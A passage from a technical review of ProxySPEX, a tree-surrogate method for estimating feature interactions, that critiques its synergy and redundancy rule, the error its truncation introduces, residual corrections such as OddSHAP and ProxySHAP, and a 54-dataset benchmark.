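With 50,000 features, 300,000 masks correspond to α ≈ 0.38. Butler and colleagues see this as a sign that ProxySPEX is efficient, but finding some interactions with this many masks doesn't show that they are accurate. On their NeurIPS poster, they report good results for film reviews and captioned images with α between 0.25 and 1. That test measured how many of the ten features with the largest Shapley values ProxySPEX found, so it assessed single features, not interactions.

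By a rough calculation, if a method compared all 1.25 billion or so pairs of images, a pair would have to account for more than about 0.012% of the variance of f to stand out from noise. With 300,000 masks, the standard error of a Fourier coefficient is about 0.18% of the standard deviation of f, and with that many pairs, chance alone would produce some estimates of six standard errors. The average single image accounts for at most 0.002% of the variance, since the total is divided among 50,000 images. ProxySPEX considers far fewer pairs, which lowers the threshold somewhat, but it can still reliably detect only unusually strong interactions.

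### Telling synergy from redundancy

Butler and colleagues convert each surrogate to AND coefficients and classify interactions by the signs of those coefficients. A sign's meaning depends on the class of the training images, because images of the correct class usually raise the margin and images of other classes usually lower it. The table shows four simplified cases for a test image of a horse.

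| Training images kept | Two similar horses | Two horses that help only together | Two similar dogs | Two dogs that mislead only together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| either one | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| both | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| AND coefficient of the pair | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Classification | redundant | synergistic | redundant | synergistic |

If all the images in a group share the test image's class, a positive coefficient means synergy and a negative one means redundancy, as usual. If at least one image comes from another class, the meanings are reversed. For each test image, Butler and colleagues take the group with the strongest synergy and the group with the strongest redundancy.

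The ProxySPEX paper calls this rule a heuristic that does not perfectly isolate synergy. For one test image of a frog, the rule picks two redundant bird images as the most synergistic pair. The paper attributes this to strong higher-order interactions among the bird images.

The rule has a more basic problem with groups of three. Suppose three training images of horses are near-duplicates, so any one of them raises the margin by 1 and the others add nothing. The AND coefficient of the triple is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1, so the rule classifies complete redundancy as synergy. For three near-duplicate dogs, the coefficient is −1, and the rule is wrong again. The sign distinguishes redundancy from synergy for pairs, but for triples it depends on exactly how the effect levels off.

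This matters because the paper's main illustration uses triples. It shows the six of the 60 test images with the strongest third-order interactions. One redundant triple, for a test image of a horse, consists of three dogs with similar outlines. A synergistic triple, for a test image of a car, consists of a car and two trucks. Butler and colleagues suggest that the test image shares the car's low chassis, one truck's boxy shape and the other truck's horizontal stripe.

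That description suggests that the three images help the classifier recognise the car. But the group includes trucks, so under the rule it counts as synergistic because its coefficient is negative, meaning that the images' joint effect lowers the margin for "car". The other two synergistic examples also include images from other classes. This use of "synergistic" doesn't fit the definition in the main text, where the model needs the images in combination to classify the test image correctly.

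The evidence that the groups are meaningful is visual. Butler and colleagues show the strongest pairs of each kind for 30 of the test images, and the similar-looking images among the redundant pairs are reassuring. But people can find some resemblance in almost any three photographs of vehicles, and the researchers report neither an R² for these surrogates nor a comparison with random groups from the same classes.

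Someone could test this directly, without training more classifiers, by fitting the surrogates to 250,000 of the existing ones and setting aside the other 50,000. For any three images, each of the eight combinations of present and missing would occur in about 6,250 of those 50,000, enough to measure a strong interaction.

Butler and colleagues hope this kind of analysis will lead to better ways of selecting training data, which would remove redundant examples and keep synergistic ones, but they have not tried this. With the present rule, a selection based on triples could keep sets of near-duplicates. The cost of training is a further obstacle for large language models, because every mask requires another training run.

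## Whether the proxy's interactions are the model's own

ProxySPEX reports the interactions in the trees it fits and does not measure them in the model itself. The explanation therefore omits any interaction the trees miss, and it can include one the model doesn't have if the trees split on a chance pattern in the sample. Researchers have since measured this error and proposed corrections, including in a paper that has three authors in common with ProxySPEX.

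### Misfit, truncation and conversion

Let g be the fitted trees and f̂ the surrogate left after ProxySPEX discards the small coefficients. The error in any interaction score comes from misfit, the difference between the model f and g, and truncation, the difference between g and f̂. Converting f̂ into a Shapley or Banzhaf index is exact, so it adds no error of its own, but it determines how much misfit and truncation affect the score.

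The Banzhaf interaction index of a group is (−2)^|T| F(T), so it depends on a single coefficient. If ProxySPEX discards that coefficient, the group's score becomes 0 and no other score changes. The Shapley interaction index also depends on the coefficients of larger groups. In Fourier terms it is

(−2)^|T| × Σ F(U) / (|U| − |T| + 1)

where the sum covers T itself and every larger group U that contains T and has an even number of additional features. The Shapley value of one feature among 100 therefore includes −2/3 times the coefficient of each of the 4,851 triples that contain it. ProxySPEX may discard nearly all of these as too small, but their sum can still be large.

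The optional refit removes part of the misfit. With enough queries, it gives each remaining group its true coefficient, whatever the trees estimated, so false interactions shrink towards 0. It can't restore missing groups. The trees have to find those, and more queries barely help them do so on the synthetic peak.

### A small loss of R² can remove every triple

Thies and Baniecki tested the shapiq version of ProxySPEX, which has a 95% cutoff. The cutoff reduces faithfulness only slightly, since it and R² both depend on the squared coefficients, but its effect on larger groups can be much worse.

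In the shortest film reviews, pairs account for about 12% of the variance, triples for 3% and groups of four for 1%. A 12-word review has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so the average pair accounts for 13 times as much variance as the average triple. Discarding the smallest interactions that together account for 5% of the variance could therefore remove every triple and every group of four, while lowering R² by only about 0.05.

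Butler and colleagues kept about 200 coefficients because keeping more barely improved R², but that criterion can't detect such a loss. In Thies and Baniecki's tests, raising the cutoff towards 100% brought ProxySPEX's scores closer to those of the complete trees. On COIL 2000, an insurance dataset with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9% made little difference, because it still discarded more than 48% of the coefficients. ProxySPEX also gained little from additional trees, whereas a method using the complete trees kept improving as the number of queries grew.

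### Adding back what the trees missed

The correction that several of these papers use relies on linearity. Shapley and Banzhaf scores are weighted sums of outputs, so for any group T

score of T in f = score of T in g + score of T in (f − g)

The difference f − g is the residual, and an experimenter already knows its value on every mask queried.

In the "never" and "fails" example, suppose that the proxy is the best fit with no interaction between the two words. It predicts −0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. The true outputs are 0, −1, −1 and +1, so the residuals are +0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and +0.75. The pair's interaction is 0 in the proxy and 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3 in the residuals. Adding the two gives 3, the model's true interaction. ProxySPEX's refit could not have recovered this interaction, because it is absent from the proxy.

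With real inputs, the residual is known for only a few thousand masks, so its scores must be estimated. For Banzhaf interactions and uniformly random masks, the estimate for a group T is (−2)^|T| times the average of the residuals, after flipping the sign of each residual whose mask keeps an odd number of the group's features. Every query contributes to the estimate for every group. If the queries cover all 2ⁿ masks, the corrected score is exact however poor the trees are, a property statisticians call consistency.

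*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduced this correction for scores of single features, in a method called RegressionMSR. On eight tabular datasets, with 40 queries per feature, the average error of the version with trees was 3.4 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, the best earlier estimator of Shapley values, and 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP.

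*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) states that scores from a proxy alone may never converge to the true ones, even with unlimited queries. Butler, Kang and Ramchandran worked on both this paper and ProxySPEX, so it is the closest thing to a reply from ProxySPEX's developers. The paper's method, OddSHAP, uses ProxySPEX only to choose groups of features. It keeps groups with an odd number of features, the only ones that affect Shapley values, and then estimates the scores with a regression that is consistent even if the selection misses some groups.

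The table shows how many times smaller each method's mean squared error was than that of trees alone, with about 100 queries per feature.

| Model or dataset explained | Features | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 4.7 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| IL60 (synthetic data) | 60 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 31 |
| Crime (tabular data) | 101 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 41 |

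In these four cases, even LeverageSHAP, which fits only one score per feature, was more accurate than uncorrected trees, so the proxy's bias is a problem for Shapley values at this budget. But Witter and colleagues note that in the ProxySPEX paper's experiments, ProxySPEX was more accurate than KernelSHAP up to about five queries per feature and less accurate beyond that. For 100 features, that is about 500 queries, fewer than the smallest budget of 1,300 in the main ProxySPEX experiments. These comparisons concern single features, so they don't measure how accurate the trees' interactions are.

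### The same queries for fitting and correcting

Reusing the training queries makes the residuals too small, because boosted trees fit the masks they were trained on more closely than other masks. If the trees reproduce every training output exactly, the correction is 0, even when they predict new masks badly.

Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the queries into ten parts, fit the trees to nine and calculate the correction on the tenth. They repeat this for each part and average the ten results. With trees, cross-fitting was more accurate than using all queries for both steps in 90 of 112 combinations of dataset and type of score. Using all queries for both steps typically gave an error 1.8 times as large, but ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

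For interactions, Thies and Baniecki found that using separate queries for the two steps made the estimates worse, so their method uses every query in both steps. They compared this only with a single split, in which each query serves one step. Cross-fitting also uses every query in both steps, but never for the same set of trees. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that cross-fitting would also improve interaction scores.

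### Reading interactions from the leaves

Thies and Baniecki's method, ProxySHAP, extends the residual correction to groups. It also calculates the trees' interactions without a Fourier expansion, so it doesn't need to truncate them.

A mask reaches a given leaf only if it keeps certain features and removes certain others. Suppose the path requires r features to be present and ℓ to be absent, and the leaf has the value c. If every feature of group T is on that path, the leaf adds

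c × (−1)^u / 2^(ℓ + r − |T|)

to the group's Banzhaf interaction, where u is the number of T's features that must be absent. If any feature of T is not on the path, the leaf adds nothing. The score is the sum over all leaves.

In the tree for the AND of features 1 and 2, only one leaf has a non-zero value, which is 1. This leaf requires both features, so r = 2 and ℓ = 0. It adds 1/2⁰ = 1 to the pair's score and 1/2¹ = 0.5 to each feature's score. These match the scores from the Fourier coefficients, 4 × 1/4 and −2 × (−1/4). Other indices need only a different weight in place of the power of 2, and the method covers ten types of score.

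Scoring one group takes work proportional to the number of nodes in the trees. A tree of depth ten has at most 1,024 leaves, and each path contains at most 45 pairs, so scoring every pair takes at most about 46,000 additions. The Fourier expansion of the same tree can have 4¹⁰ coefficients, about a million. In tests on nine datasets, reading the leaves was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than the Fourier method, except for third-order interactions in trees of depth three, where the Fourier method was sometimes slightly faster.

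ProxySPEX has to truncate mainly because its refit has one unknown for every coefficient it keeps. The leaf formula would not remove that limit, but ProxySPEX could use it to calculate coefficients up to a chosen order without fully expanding deep trees, since a Banzhaf interaction is a rescaled Fourier coefficient.

### When the correction adds more error than it removes

The correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, and the random error grows quickly with the size of the groups. Thies and Baniecki prove that for Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2, the variance of such an estimate is at most a constant times

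M² × n^(k−1) / number of queries

where M is the largest magnitude of the function being estimated, here the residual. The proof assumes that every mask size from 0 to n is equally likely. It doesn't strictly apply when the same queries also train the trees, but it explains the pattern in their experiments.

With 100 features and 5,000 queries, the ratio n^(k−1) / queries is 100/5,000 = 0.02 for pairs and 10,000/5,000 = 2 for triples. The exact expression for the variance factor, also in the proof, gives 0.045 for pairs and 1.15 for triples. The rest of the table assumes that the trees' predictions are wrong by 0.1 on every mask.

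| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| n^(k−1) / queries | 0.02 | 2 |
| Exact variance factor / queries | 0.045 | 1.15 |
| Standard error of each score | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Squared errors summed over all groups | 2.2 | 1,900 |

Suppose the model has ten real interactions of the given order, each of size 1, so their squares sum to 10. For pairs, the noise from the correction is 22% of that total, which may be acceptable if the trees missed several of the real pairs. For triples, the noise is almost 190 times the total. Reporting 0 for every triple would give an error of only 100%, so the trees alone are likely to be far better than the corrected scores.

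Most of the damage comes from the number of groups the correction scores. The trees give non-zero scores only to groups that share a path, but the correction gives a score to almost every group, and nearly all of those scores are noise. The list of groups also becomes too long for a person to read.

Thies and Baniecki recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise it only if the number of queries is much greater than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the interaction size. At 100 features, 5,000 queries is 50 times that threshold for pairs and half of it for triples. In their experiments on medium-sized inputs, however, the correction helped only with more than 10,000 queries, so 5,000 may be too few even for pairs. On 32 tabular datasets, it improved pairwise Shapley scores for inputs of up to 90 features when the number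 of queries was large. For triples, it made results worse above 30 features.

ProxySPEX's own masks, which are all equally likely, would reduce the noise in Banzhaf interactions. The variance factor would be 4^k for any number of features. With the same numbers as in the table, the summed squared errors would be 0.16 for pairs and 21 for triples, so correcting pairs would be reasonable even at 100 features, but triples would still be too noisy to correct. The Banzhaf experiments instead used masks of evenly distributed sizes. With those masks, the correction stopped helping with pairs at about 35 features, even with 35,000 queries.

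### The benchmark on 54 datasets

Thies and Baniecki compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and several sampling methods. KernelSHAP-IQ extends the regression behind SHAP to interactions, with one unknown for each group up to the chosen order. They measured relative squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores, and averaged it over 30 explained outputs per dataset.

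Before ProxySHAP, the best method was ProxySPEX with few queries and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. ProxySHAP had lower errors than both in most cases, often by orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was still better for pairwise Shapley interactions on a few datasets with about 30 to 36 features, if it had enough queries. For triples, some version of ProxySHAP had the lowest error on every dataset. The paper shows these errors in graphs and doesn't give a typical ratio between the methods' errors.

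Only one of the benchmark's 54 datasets, a set of film reviews, is language data. Of the rest, 46 are tabular, five are image tasks, and two concern molecules.

| Test | Model | Features | Queries | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 14 | at most 16,384 different masks | relative error, 30 reviews |
| Images with captions | two versions of CLIP | about 60–72 | 1,000–100,000 | removal and insertion, 200 pairs |
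| Images with captions | CLIP-ViT-B/16 | about 60–72 | 100–10,000 | R², 30 pairs |

The only text in the benchmark has 14 words, so the researchers could evaluate every mask to get the true scores. But the text is far shorter than the inputs SPEX and ProxySPEX were designed for.

For images with captions, the true interactions are unknown, so the researchers ranked patches and words by their scores and measured how quickly the output changed as they added or removed the highest-ranked ones. With the same number of queries, ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and FIxLIP, an earlier regression method for CLIP. In a separate test, it needed substantially fewer queries than ProxySPEX to reach the same R².

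The version of ProxySHAP that did best on captions did not use the residual correction, which took extra time without improving the results. ProxySHAP's advantage on these larger inputs therefore can't come from removing the proxy's bias. The researchers also gave ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP the same trees, so the advantage must come from how each method uses them. The cutoff tests suggest that truncation is the main reason. ProxySPEX's refit could also contribute, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

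### What the benchmark measures

Butler and colleagues' goal for ProxySPEX is to predict masked outputs with a short list of groups, which is different from achieving a low relative error on pairs and triples. In the 12-word review, a surrogate without triples would have a relative error of 100% on triples and still lose almost no R². ProxySHAP's scores are better for someone who wants to know how strongly three particular sentences interact, but the benchmark doesn't show that they are better for reconstructing f with 200 terms.

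The R² test on captions comes closest to ProxySPEX's purpose, but it allows only single features and pairs, so larger groups can't contribute. Its formula also divides the squared error by the sum of squared outputs rather than by the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. If the outputs averaged 10 with a standard deviation of 1, always predicting 10 would score 0.99 by this formula and 0 by the usual one. The two papers' R² scores are therefore not comparable unless the outputs were first centred on zero.

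ProxySPEX also ran without its usual tuning. Thies and Baniecki fitted both ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX with the default settings of XGBoost, a boosting package: 100 trees of depth six. Butler and colleagues choose among 18 combinations of settings, all with at least 500 trees. Using the same trees for both methods allows a fair comparison of what happens after fitting, but it doesn't show how well ProxySPEX would have done with its published tuning. On datasets with more than 1,000 features, Thies and Baniecki tried 2,000 shallower trees, which improved ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX.

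The benchmark's choice of models probably favours tree proxies in general. For tabular inputs with more than 25 features, the researchers explained tree ensembles because they could calculate the true interaction scores exactly. Of the benchmark's 25 datasets with more than 25 features, 24 use tree ensembles, and the other is a molecular task with 35 features. A tree proxy should fit a tree ensemble more easily than it fits a language model. Thies and Baniecki acknowledge this possible bias and point to the results on neural networks, where ProxySHAP kept its advantage. They are also evaluating their own method, and Witter and Fumagalli worked on both ProxySHAP and OddSHAP, so the papers are not independent confirmations of each other.

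None of these experiments measures how many of ProxySPEX's interactions are false when it is applied to a long prompt for a text-generating model. A user can test an individual interaction without a proxy. For a pair, the user chooses a random setting of the other features and makes the four queries that the interaction formula needs. Averaging the results over many settings gives an unbiased estimate of the pair's Banzhaf interaction. With 1,000 queries, the user can test 250 settings, which gives a standard error of about 6% of the standard deviation of the individual results. A group of five needs 32 queries per setting, so 1,000 queries are enough for only 31 settings, and this percentage rises to 18%. The test can show that an interaction is false, but it can't find interactions that the trees missed.
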